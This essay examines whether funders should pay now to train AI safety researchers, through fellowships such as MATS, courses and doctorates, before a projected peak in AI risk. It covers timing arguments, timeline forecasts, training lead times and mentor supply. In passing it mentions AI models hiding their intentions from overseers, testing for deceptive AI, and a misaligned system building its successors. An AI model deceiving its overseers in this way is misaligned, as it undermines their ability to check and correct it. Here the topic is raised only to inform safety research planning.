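# Training AI safety researchers early as an investment in later research productivity

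## The argument for training researchers before they are most needed

AI safety research is meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause a catastrophe. Philanthropic funders pay for this research, called direct work, and for programmes that recruit and train people who may do it later. They call the training side capacity-building or fieldbuilding, and it covers everything from a short online course to a professor's salary.

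Part of the case for capacity-building is about timing. If the danger from AI will be greatest in some future years, and researchers take time to train, then money spent now on fellowships and academic posts may produce skilled researchers when their work is most valuable. The return on this investment depends on how many trainees are still doing useful safety work in those years.

### Existential hazard and the hazard peak

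Existential hazard is the probability per year of a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Published estimates usually cover much longer periods. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) collects several, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The same total risk can correspond to very different annual hazards. If h(t) is the hazard in year t, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a period is the product of 1 − h(t) across its years. A constant hazard of about 0.23% a year over the eighty years from 2020 gives a total risk of one in six. If all of that risk fell within a single decade, the hazard would be about 1.8% in each year of that decade, eight times as high.

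The hazard peak is the period when existential hazard from AI is highest, assuming that it rises and then falls. It would rise if AI systems gained power faster than people learned to control them. It would fall if researchers found reliable methods of control, or if advanced AI itself helped to guard against further dangers. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for an older, broader version of this idea, in which a civilisation acquires the means to destroy itself before it acquires the restraint to live with them, and is fairly safe if it survives the interval. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model of the idea, hazard rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of a safety sector. As people grow richer, they value additional consumption less and survival more, so a society that allocates its labour optimally moves workers into safety, and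 hazard climbs for a time and then drops towards zero.

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. He argues that if powerful technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology should make the future even more dangerous, and that Aschenbrenner's result depends on optimal allocation and on treating consumption, not technology, as the driver of risk. He leaves aside the argument most relevant to funders of AI safety, that AI itself would end the dangerous period.

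*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished in 2026, argues that none of these probabilities is based on a validated model or method. Nobody has measured the level of hazard, so its rise and fall are best treated as an assumption.

### What the money pays for

The field is small but has grown quickly. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. These figures are individual authors' estimates and include policy and other non-technical staff, so the number of researchers is lower.

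The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), written by a member of its capacity-building team, reports that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team has 11 staff, who make up a third of the foundation's grantmaking capacity on AI. The 2025 total is an upper bound on what this one team spent on training researchers, because the team also covers other global catastrophic risks and its larger grantees include a conference organiser, a journalism fellowship, co-working spaces and 80,000 Hours.

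The best-known type of programme is the short mentored fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises a newcomer's project, typically for a few months. MATS, which Stanford students started as a part-time project, is a leading example. SPAR runs a similar programme remotely, while GovAI and IAPS run fellowships for people going into policy. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that such programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 other fellows. If not many more than a thousand people worked in the field full-time in 2025, the 2026 intake of research fellows alone would outnumber them.

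Courses reach more people with fewer staff. BlueDot Impact has a team of seven and has taught more than 7,000 people since 2021. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. That figure is hard to reconcile with the same guide's total for the field, unless most people in AI safety have taken a BlueDot course, the two counts use different definitions of an AI safety role, or the field has grown a good deal since 2025.

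University groups reach people even earlier in their careers, through reading groups, retreats and introductions. Gabriel Wu, now on the alignment staff at OpenAI, told Bergal that he joined a weekly discussion in a Harvard dining hall as a first-year student, then attended a workshop and a technical bootcamp, and then applied for an internship at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. Bergal says she picked such stories by hand, but they do show that a single researcher in the field often passes through four or five programmes, each of which may later count that person as a success.

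Doctoral funding and academic posts are slower. A doctoral grant supports one student for several years, and a post supports someone who does research and may also train dozens of students, as 80,000 Hours points out. Some grants go directly to individuals, such as the Long-Term Future Fund grant that let Marius Hobbhahn begin safety research in 2022 alongside his doctorate in machine learning. He paused the doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

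### The six premises

The simplest argument for training safety researchers doesn't involve timing. Bergal calls it the multiplier effect. A person who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to take up safety work for life nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. The argument for training researchers before a hazard peak is more demanding and has six premises.

1. Safety labour is worth more near the peak. A year of skilled work done then reduces existential hazard by more than the same work done earlier.
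2. Skill takes time to form, and funders cannot simply buy it once the peak arrives.
3. Enough trainees stay in safety work until the peak who would not have come to it anyway.
4. Movement of trainees into capabilities work, meaning work that mainly makes AI systems more powerful, does not cancel the gain.
5. The skill that trainees acquire is still useful at the peak.
6. Training does more good per dollar than the other things a funder could do with the money, including paying for direct work now and saving it for later.

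Conclusion: funders should spend heavily on training now.

The first five premises, if true, show only that training produces something of value at the hazard peak. That value is naturally measured in peak researcher-years. A peak researcher-year is one year of work, during the hazard peak, by a trained researcher the field would otherwise have lacked. A funder could accept that training produces many peak researcher-years and still prefer to spend at an even rate. The case for front-loading (spending a larger share of a fixed budget in the early years) depends on the comparison in premise 6, which researchers have built models of optimal spending to address.

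The premises also depend on one another. If a useful researcher takes eight years to develop, funders must begin early, but trainees must also stay longer and their skills must survive more changes in the technology. If it takes only a few months, retention and skill depreciation matter much less, but so does beginning early. A commenter on Bergal's post has often seen people go from first contact to useful work in under a year, and concludes that most capacity-building still looks good even if the peak is very near. This is a fair defence of training in 2026, but a weaker one if the peak is expected in the 2040s, because a funder who expects that could wait.

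Ord's account of how the value of safety work varies with its timing supports premise 1, though some research may be worth more when done early. Premise 5 seems more open to challenge. Another participant in the same discussion guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with frontier AI systems in research ability. Others replied that newcomers will use those same systems to improve their own work, and that most of the field's effect comes through policy and public understanding. On premise 4, 80,000 Hours acknowledges, without sharing the view, that some critics think the field has done net harm, for instance by drawing attention to the economic potential of AI.

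The published evidence for premise 6 is mainly the judgement of people close to the work. Bergal believes that many recent hires at safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would accomplish more by founding or joining capacity-building groups, though she says she has no rigorous way to compare the two. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her he did not know how many of those people could do it. Her team makes the grants in question and 80,000 Hours receives some of them, so neither is disinterested. One participant in the discussion addresses timing more directly, expecting donors who hold Anthropic shares to bring far more money into the field soon, at which point the field will be short of people rather than money. If that is right, spending on training now also makes later donations easier to spend well.

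### Three candidate dates for the peak

Forecasters predict when AI capabilities will arrive, but they choose different capabilities, and none gives a date for the hazard peak. Three recent forecasts still provide an early, a middle and a late date against which to test the premises.

The early date, 2027, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during that year unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

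Their main evidence is a November 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article also reports that most people in the field still expect extreme risks to be a few years away.

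The early date has also moved a lot in one year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automating coding, a lesser milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported little further change, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group had settled on 2027.

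Others who read the same evidence are more cautious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that such forecasts extrapolate from tidy benchmark tasks. He points to OpenAI's internal data, which show that the length of real research tasks AI can reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than these forecasts imply.

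Metaculus (2020), a platform that pools the predictions of many forecasters, opened a question in January 2020 on when the first general AI system will appear. In October 2025 the median answer was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives similar figures for February 2026, with a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. It also notes two faults in the question's definition of general AI: it requires general robotic ability, which may come late, but not the ability to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights. As of June 2026, the median answer to a looser Metaculus question, on "weakly general" AI, was June 2028.

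The late date, 2050, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting events) in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. Both groups have reason to revise towards earlier dates. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. A model passed three hours in May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored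 a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

The three dates differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events, so an average would mean little. Each date is also only a proxy for the hazard peak. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system on commercial sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could run a dangerous system internally, or at much greater expense, years before that. The AI Futures date probably falls before the peak, because Lifland and colleagues think the danger comes after a company has a superhuman AI researcher, when it uses a system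 with the wrong goals to build its successors. The deliberate slowdown they urge would delay the milestone and might also lower the peak.

The date at which researchers are assumed to be most needed also determines which kinds of training can help in time. If the need peaks at the end of 2027, a student who begins a doctorate in late 2026 will not have finished it, and only fellowships, short courses and moves by people who already have research skills could add much labour by then. A peak in 2033 leaves time for a doctorate and perhaps two years of work after it. For a peak in 2050, the people who could be trained in time include today's six-year-olds, who will be thirty that year.

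## Why the value of safety work depends on when it is done

According to premise 1, a year of skilled safety work reduces existential hazard more when done near the peak. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) describes one effect that makes later labour more valuable and four that make some kinds of earlier labour more valuable. Ord concluded that people working on existential risk should put more effort into preparation over the following decade, and more into research on specific risks in the decades after.

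### Ord's five effects

Nearsightedness is the effect that favours waiting. The further off a danger is, the less anyone knows about what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Ord gives the example of someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. It may later turn out that AI was not the largest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord does not blame her for failing to foresee this, but he faults her for leaving so much to luck, since she would have achieved more by working later, when she knew more.

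Course setting means changing the direction of an effort that is going the wrong way, and an early correction saves more than a late one. Ord imagines a movement that is training specialists in one risk when it should be training people who could work on any of several. He counts his own essay as course setting.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that take little upkeep. Getting a degree early in a career makes sense because it leaves more years to use the degree. Organisations can improve themselves too, above all by making their own collapse less likely.

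Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Money invested at a real return of a few per cent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people to a cause can increase labour much faster, and Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" of later labour. This growth levels off once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

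Serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Builders cannot start the second storey of a skyscraper before they finish the first, no matter how many people are working on it. If safety depends on a long sequence of discoveries, someone has to start early. Ord was least certain of this effect, and the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

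Ord also estimated roughly that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or course setting could plausibly produce ten times as much value. He did not derive either figure or say what the tenfold gain is measured against. If the baseline in both cases is an hour of later research, an hour of early growth would be worth more than a hundred hours of early specific research. This is a large difference to base on one person's judgement, and Ord suggested that quantitative models might improve on it.

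Both figures also assume a long wait. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate of when there would be an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the sample. He therefore expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. If the risk peaks in 2027, there is little nearsightedness left and growth has almost no time to compound, so the same analysis now favours direct work over preparation. A funder who expects the peak in 2050 is in much the same position as Ord was in 2014.

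### Early spending and late labour

Training researchers avoids part of this conflict between doing safety work early and doing it late. The funder pays now, but the researchers do most of their work later, when they can see the danger more clearly.

Suppose that an hour of research today is worth a tenth as much as an hour at the peak, in line with Ord's figure. An experienced researcher then does more good by teaching for an hour than by doing research for an hour if the teaching leads to more than six minutes of additional research at the peak. If research were equally valuable at any date, the teaching would have to lead to more than an hour of additional research. So premise 1, if true, makes training much easier to justify, even when most trainees leave.

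But late labour can still suffer from nearsightedness. Suppose a student spends 2027 learning a method for interpreting one type of AI model, and by the peak in 2033 developers have abandoned that type. The student is available in the right year, but someone chose their training based on what was known in 2027. This could easily happen. Ord observes in *Broad Timelines*, an essay from early 2026, that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the kind of neural network that most of those models use.

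When researchers train early, it matters whether the skills they learn are general or specific. General skills, such as designing experiments, writing reliable software or judging which of several problems is most urgent, are useful whichever danger or technology turns out to matter. Specific skills are useful only if a particular method, type of system or account of the danger is still relevant. Ord similarly argued that money, political influence and advocates are less exposed to nearsightedness than specialist research, because people can redirect them to whatever the final steps require.

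Specific training can still be the better choice. A general course adds value g to a researcher's work at the peak. A specific course adds s if its subject is still relevant then, which has probability p, so it is better when p × s is greater than g. If it would add three times as much as the general course, it needs a better than one in three chance of staying relevant. That condition is easy to meet for a peak in 2027 and hard to meet for one in 2050, though the answer depends on how fast the particular skill depreciates.

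People often acquire general skills by doing specific work. Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, spent a year after his degree on three safety internships. He told Bergal that his theoretical work in one was more or less useless and his empirical work in another was not particularly impactful. Yet he learned real skills, came to see safety research as a possible career and went on to a job at Anthropic. The year achieved little as direct work but seems to have been well spent as self-improvement, although Bergal chose her examples from people who succeeded.

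### Research on systems that exist

Ord briefly mentions another reason to wait, which is that later researchers will have better tools. In AI safety, some of the most important tools are the AI systems themselves. Researchers can't measure whether a model hides its intentions from its overseers until a model is capable of hiding them. Before then, they can only reason about hypothetical systems or experiment on weak ones, and they may not learn for years whether their conclusions apply to more capable models. Capable models can also write code and run experiments, so researchers can get more done in an hour.

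Marius Hobbhahn's career fits this pattern. In his first week at university, in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He studied cognitive science, computer science and then machine learning. He concluded only in 2023 that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it. If he had specialised in testing for deception in 2015, he would have had no suitable models to test.

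Some work will still come too late, because developers and governments will already have made the choices it was meant to influence. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which gives people a chance to check it. If companies switch to models whose reasoning nobody can read, and build their products around them, a researcher who arrives several years later with a good argument for readable reasoning may find no company willing to switch back. A new regulator also needs time to hire staff and gain legal powers before it can enforce anything. Ord warns in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world probably won't be resolved until the transformation is already happening, when only the crudest responses will be possible.

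The value of an hour's work therefore probably rises as the danger becomes clearer, then falls as the remaining choices disappear. The timing of the fall depends on the type of work. A test for dangerous behaviour can be useful shortly before a company releases a model, but a safer way to build models has to be ready before the company trains one, and a treaty has to be in force before countries are tempted to break it. Premise 1 is more convincing for testing and monitoring than for alternative designs or policy, and people who train for design or policy work need to be ready well before the peak.

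Nobody knows when the peak will come, so anyone starting a slow project has to allow for the chance of finishing too late. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The reduction is much larger for anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Ord includes doctorates and the training of promising students among the slow projects that people in the field probably undervalue.

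Ord also gives a reason to doubt premise 1. AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. Two readers of his 2014 essay had already debated a version of this. One argued that a person who starts while the field is small does a larger share of the total work. The other replied that early researchers solve the easiest problems and leave harder ones for later researchers, so the effects cancel out. The reply holds if later researchers would have solved the easy problems in time, but they might not if the peak is near and the field is small.

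### The multiplier argument and its limits

Bergal's multiplier argument for recruiting an equally talented friend, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, also relies on Ord's growth effect. If recruitment takes up a small fraction f of the recruiter's career, the two friends together do 2 − f careers' worth of direct work, almost twice what the recruiter would have done alone.

Bergal says the argument depends on how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. To combine these conditions, let q be the chance that recruitment succeeds, let the recruit's career be worth a times the recruiter's, and let f be the fraction of the recruiter's career spent recruiting. Recruiting is better than direct work when q × a is greater than f. If recruiting takes two years of a forty-year career, f is one-twentieth, so even a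 one in ten chance of recruiting someone equally good would be enough.

Her evidence mainly concerns q. In 2023 her team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. Bergal acknowledges that the team found some respondents through capacity-building organisations, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had its grantees in mind. Both problems probably inflate the figure. The survey also left out people these programmes had failed to interest, so it cannot show how often recruitment works.

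Wage (2012) made a bolder version of this argument fourteen years earlier in *The haste consideration*, guessing that most people could recruit someone at least as effective as themselves in under two years. The recruit could then match everything the recruiter did afterwards, so those two years might be worth more than the rest of the recruiter's life. Wage concluded that years of study are a major drawback of a career, whereas Ord counts study among the things to do early. Wage's argument works best if newcomers lack only commitment. If they also lack skill (premise 2), somebody has to pay for the years they spend acquiring it.

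Both versions count the recruit's whole career, which makes sense only if there is time for all of it. Suppose only the next twelve months matter. A researcher spends three of them recruiting a friend, who then needs six months to become useful. The researcher contributes nine months of work and the friend three, for a total of twelve, which the researcher would have done alone.

The argument also can't be applied indefinitely, because every recruit could use it to justify recruiting someone else. If each member of a field of 1,000 people brought in one new person a year, and every newcomer did the same, the field would pass a million members in ten years without having done any research. It would run out of talented recruits long before then. In *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, Wildeford (2015) compares this to a "Club Club" he joked about at college, whose only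 activity would be recruiting and keeping members. He adds that each extra level of recruitment is another step that can fail. If a plan has five steps and each has a 70% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 17% chance. Wildeford accepts that such a plan may still be worth trying if the payoff is large enough.

Wildeford objects to recruiting first and doing the research later because nobody knows how much time there is, so nobody knows when to switch. He also quotes Jeff Kaufman, who doubted that a movement designed for growth could become one designed to help people. In AI safety, the switch would have to come early enough for the last recruits to become useful before the value of safety work peaks.

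Wildeford planned to divide his own donations equally between direct work and "meta" work, which includes recruitment and fundraising. In his reply, *Why we need more meta*, Ben Todd guessed that meta work should ideally get 10–20% of the effective altruism movement's resources, and estimated that it got less than 5%. Neither figure applies directly to AI safety in 2026, since both writers were considering a wider range of causes and they defined meta work differently. But even these two supporters of meta work wanted at least half of the resources to go to other work.

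### The objections of 2014 and a look back in 2026

Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter gave several reasons to do at least some direct research early. The commenter argued that a movement needs something to gather around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. People also learn things from doing research that they can't learn from planning it, just as software developers learn by trying out an early version. Finally, the commenter warned that a movement may disband or lose interest before the time for research arrives.

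Ord had anticipated part of this, accepting in his essay that early research can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect and help to raise money. He valued it mainly for those indirect benefits, whereas the commenter thought its direct value counted too. For training, the indirect benefits alone may justify doing some research early. A mentored fellowship needs mentors who have done safety research, so a field that postponed all its research would have few people able to teach it. Training also supports research, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Bergal that people who do direct work should spend more time on capacity-building.

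In January 2026 Toby Tremlett reopened the forum's discussion of Ord's essay by asking readers whether, over the previous decade, they should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. Mjreard leaned towards yes, because the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand and had repeatedly drawn resources away from successful sources of growth, but was cautious because the decade had been a marked success. Ulf Graf thought that more investment in growth might have been worthwhile. Clara Torres Latorre said that her answer depended largely on her view that the debate was influenced too much by people who expect dangerous AI soon. These are a few personal opinions about effective altruism as a whole, so they are weak evidence about AI safety.

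The growth of the safety field is somewhat better evidence. 80,000 Hours counts a "few dozen" people in the field in 2017. If that means about fifty, the field grew by roughly 45% a year to reach over a thousand people by 2025. Ord had expected double-digit growth until the most interested people had joined. It is harder to say how much of this growth funders caused, because public interest in AI rose sharply over the same period.

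## How long it takes to train a productive researcher, and what limits the number

According to premise 2, skill takes time to form, so a funder who waits for the hazard peak cannot buy it then. How long this takes depends on what a productive researcher must be able to do. A newcomer may run useful experiments for a supervisor long before they can choose a good problem for themselves, and may choose good problems for themselves long before they can choose them for a team.

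Lead time is the time from the start of training to a given level of output. It differs for supervised work, independent research and agenda-setting. In supervised work, a researcher contributes usefully to a project that someone more experienced has shaped and regularly checks. Independent researchers choose and finish projects without close guidance. Agenda-setters start a line of research that other people go on to pursue, and mentor or employ some of them.

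### Supervised work

When a reader asked whether short AI timelines favour direct work, Bergal replied that she had often seen people, even some university students, go from first contact to useful work in under a year. She made a partial exception for programmes aimed at much younger people, though another participant replied that some high-school students manage it too. Bergal didn't define useful work or say how many people she had in mind, and as a grantmaker, she probably hears more about the trainees who did well.

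Training can be quick. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes the career of Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who went to a retreat as a student in 2022. Someone he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant on Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamp and gave him three weeks to learn the material. He had expected to spend three days in the San Francisco Bay Area but stayed six weeks, and the job led to an internship at Redwood. He had a head start, though, because another researcher had already taught him practical machine learning at university.

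The main MATS fellowship is full time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Each fellow works on a research project with a mentor, who meets them for at least an hour a week. Most fellows also meet a research manager weekly to discuss what is holding up their project. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. Policy fellowships are about as long. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes a three-month fellowship in which people early in their careers and established professionals new to the field work on a governance project.

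MATS ran a voluntary survey of its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and the 123 replies give a rough idea of how soon fellows publish. Of the 30 respondents from the seventh cohort, which started in January 2025, 22 reported a publication. Of the 33 from the eighth, which started in June, 12 did. A first publication within nine months of starting therefore seems common among respondents. However, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and a publication is only loose evidence of usefulness.

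The lead time includes the wait for the fellowship to begin as well as the fellowship itself. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives an application deadline of 6 September 2026 for a programme that runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, so a successful applicant finishes seven months after applying. Allowing for some preparation beforehand, up to a year is a reasonable estimate of the lead time to supervised work for people who already have technical skills.

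### Independent research

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They told him that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

The missing ability is what researchers call research taste, which means being able to spot promising directions, choose projects of a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. Teichman describes it as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. On ten-point scales, fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort reported average improvements of 1.9 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.5 in depth of technical skill and 1.35 in taste. The lowest figure, 1.25, was for constructing a theory of change, meaning an account of how their research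 would reduce the danger. The differences are small and the fellows were judging themselves, so this is only weak evidence that taste takes longer to develop.

MATS fellows can continue their projects in an extension, with less frequent help from their mentors. The extension lasted four months in winter 2024–25 and now lasts six to twelve. Most fellows take it up. MATS put the share at about 75% in an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme and at over 80% in one for its autumn programme. A typical fellow therefore trains for nine to fifteen months rather than three. Someone in the winter 2027 cohort would finish between 13 and 20 months after the application deadline.

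The traditional route is a doctorate, which commonly takes three to four years in Britain and five to six in the United States. Some of that time goes on coursework or teaching, but a doctoral student also gets several chances to choose a problem and find out whether it was a good choice. A fellow with a single project and a mentor who has strong views about it may not get any.

People who arrive with research experience can plausibly become independent researchers in one to two years, and those who come straight from a first degree and take an American doctorate can plausibly do so in five or six. Some people will be quicker, and many will never get there. Nobody has followed a whole cohort to see how long independence takes.

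### Setting an agenda and mentoring others

The best evidence on how long researchers take to start setting research agendas comes from individual careers. Neel Nanda finished his undergraduate degree in 2020 and never did a doctorate. After a year of internships, he joined Anthropic and worked under Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models. By the winter of 2023–24, he was a returning MATS mentor and had his own training course. He went from graduate to mentor in about three years and has now worked with around 60 MATS fellows.

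Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research about a year after he began safety research in 2022, but about eight years after he started university. He spent part of those eight years on degrees meant to prepare him for safety work. His career could therefore support an estimate of either one year or eight for training a founder, depending on where the count starts.

Ryan Kidd's case is similar. He was doing a doctorate in physics when he came to believe, around 2020, that advanced AI might arrive soon. He took an introductory course, applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations and joined the MATS pilot. During the programme he sent one of its organisers a document on how he would improve it, and he has helped to lead MATS since late 2022. He took about two years to become influential in the field, but he already had several years of scientific training, and his role was to organise research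 rather than set a research agenda.

Bergal's examples are all successes, so they show how fast the process can go but are weak evidence of how fast it usually goes. MATS mentors assessed a broader group of 56 fellows in winter 2023–24. They thought that 77% could write a first-author paper for a leading conference within the next year, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 16%, or about nine people, could found a new safety research organisation. These are predictions by people who had just spent months helping the fellows, and those who could found an organisation may not do so.

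Three to eight years is a reasonable estimate of how long researchers take to start setting research agendas, though it is based only on those who succeeded. MATS reached a similar view after interviewing 31 leading figures in the field in 2024. It concluded that people who create new research agendas need long immersion in the subject and its debates, whereas people who carry out experiments can learn mostly through technical work and on the job.

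### Training and selection

Fellowships have short lead times partly because they admit people who have already done the longest part of their training, paid for by universities, employers and the applicants themselves. In winter 2023–24, 28% of MATS fellows had a doctorate or were working towards one, though only 10% had completed one. Another 30% had a master's degree or were studying for one. MATS told prospective applicants that its ideal candidate had technical research experience at postgraduate level or, for some mentors, engineering experience instead.

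Selection has become stricter since then. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants for that cohort. For summer 2026 MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every eighteen applicants. Applicants who passed an initial screen for its empirical track received a composite score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied the research-skills part of an applicant's score by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. An applicant with otherwise full marks whose research was in a distant field would therefore score 0.80 overall instead of 1.00. This favours people who can already do much of what the programme teaches, which makes sense if places are scarce, but makes it hard to tell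 how much of a fellow's later success the programme produced.

Neel Nanda's MATS stream trains candidates while selecting among them. For summer 2026, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), about 32 candidates would take a five-week online course, and some would then continue to the full programme. In a similar course he ran in winter 2023–24, 30 participants spent three weeks on lectures, papers and pair programming, then two weeks on a research sprint. He chose 10 of them, mainly by how well they did in the sprint. The other 20 also learned something, but they aren't among the fellows whose later careers MATS can cite.

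Employers also use fellowships to identify good people. They told Teichman that having worked with a candidate, or hearing about them from a colleague whose judgement they trust, is better evidence than credentials, interviews or publications. Some suggested four-week work trials designed only to assess job candidates, which would produce less research but let organisations screen four or five times as many people.

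In the 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 respondents credited the program with increasing their research or technical skill, which was the most common answer. Benefits that help someone get hired were mentioned more often in total, with 30 respondents citing a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Respondents could apparently give several answers.

If fellowships mainly pick out people who are already capable, a funder could wait until the peak is close and then recruit from the much larger population of machine learning researchers and software engineers, so premise 2 would be false for supervised work. Waiting wouldn't work for agenda-setters, because much of their usefulness comes from experience in AI safety, which very few people outside the field have. The argument for starting early is therefore strongest for agenda-setters, who take the longest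 to develop. A three-month fellowship can help them but can't produce them by itself.

The first 120 people chosen from 2,200 will usually need less training than the next 500. As programmes grow, they may have to admit less prepared people, who would take longer to become productive. MATS said in its review of the winter 2023–24 programme that the applicants it only just rejected were generally quite talented, so it probably had some room to grow before reaching that point.

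### Who will supervise them

A field can have plenty of applicants and money but still be short of places for trainees, because every trainee needs a mentor and mentoring takes time from the mentor's other work. MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, and 95% said that taking on another fellow would slow their own projects.

Mentoring a cohort takes relatively little time in total. Fellows in that cohort reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them, with a median of two. For 63 fellows over a ten-week programme, that comes to about 1,900 hours, or roughly one year of full-time work by one researcher. The fellows did about 630 weeks of research in that time, which is more than twelve years of full-time work. The estimate leaves out time spent choosing fellows and reading their drafts outside meetings, and it may count group meetings more than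 once. Still, it suggests that the number of researchers trained is limited by the supply of suitable mentors rather than by the hours mentoring takes.

MATS has found more of them every year for which it gives figures. The counts below come from its cohort pages, including *Summer 2022* and *Summer 2025*, and its published reviews.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
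| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

MATS's review of the winter 2023–24 cohort also gives a count of 23 mentors, which would make the ratio 2.7. With either count, the number of fellows per mentor fell over four years, because the number of fellows roughly quadrupled while the number of mentors rose fourteenfold. The ratio doesn't show how much attention each fellow gets, because several mentors may share a project and some mentors take many more fellows than others. In winter 2024–25, when there were two fellows per mentor overall, the median fellow shared a mentor with two others.

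More people want to mentor than MATS can use. For that winter's programme, 87 people applied to mentor and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS had room for about 80 fellows. The following summer, 115 people applied to mentor. This seems to contradict the idea that mentors are the main limit on training.

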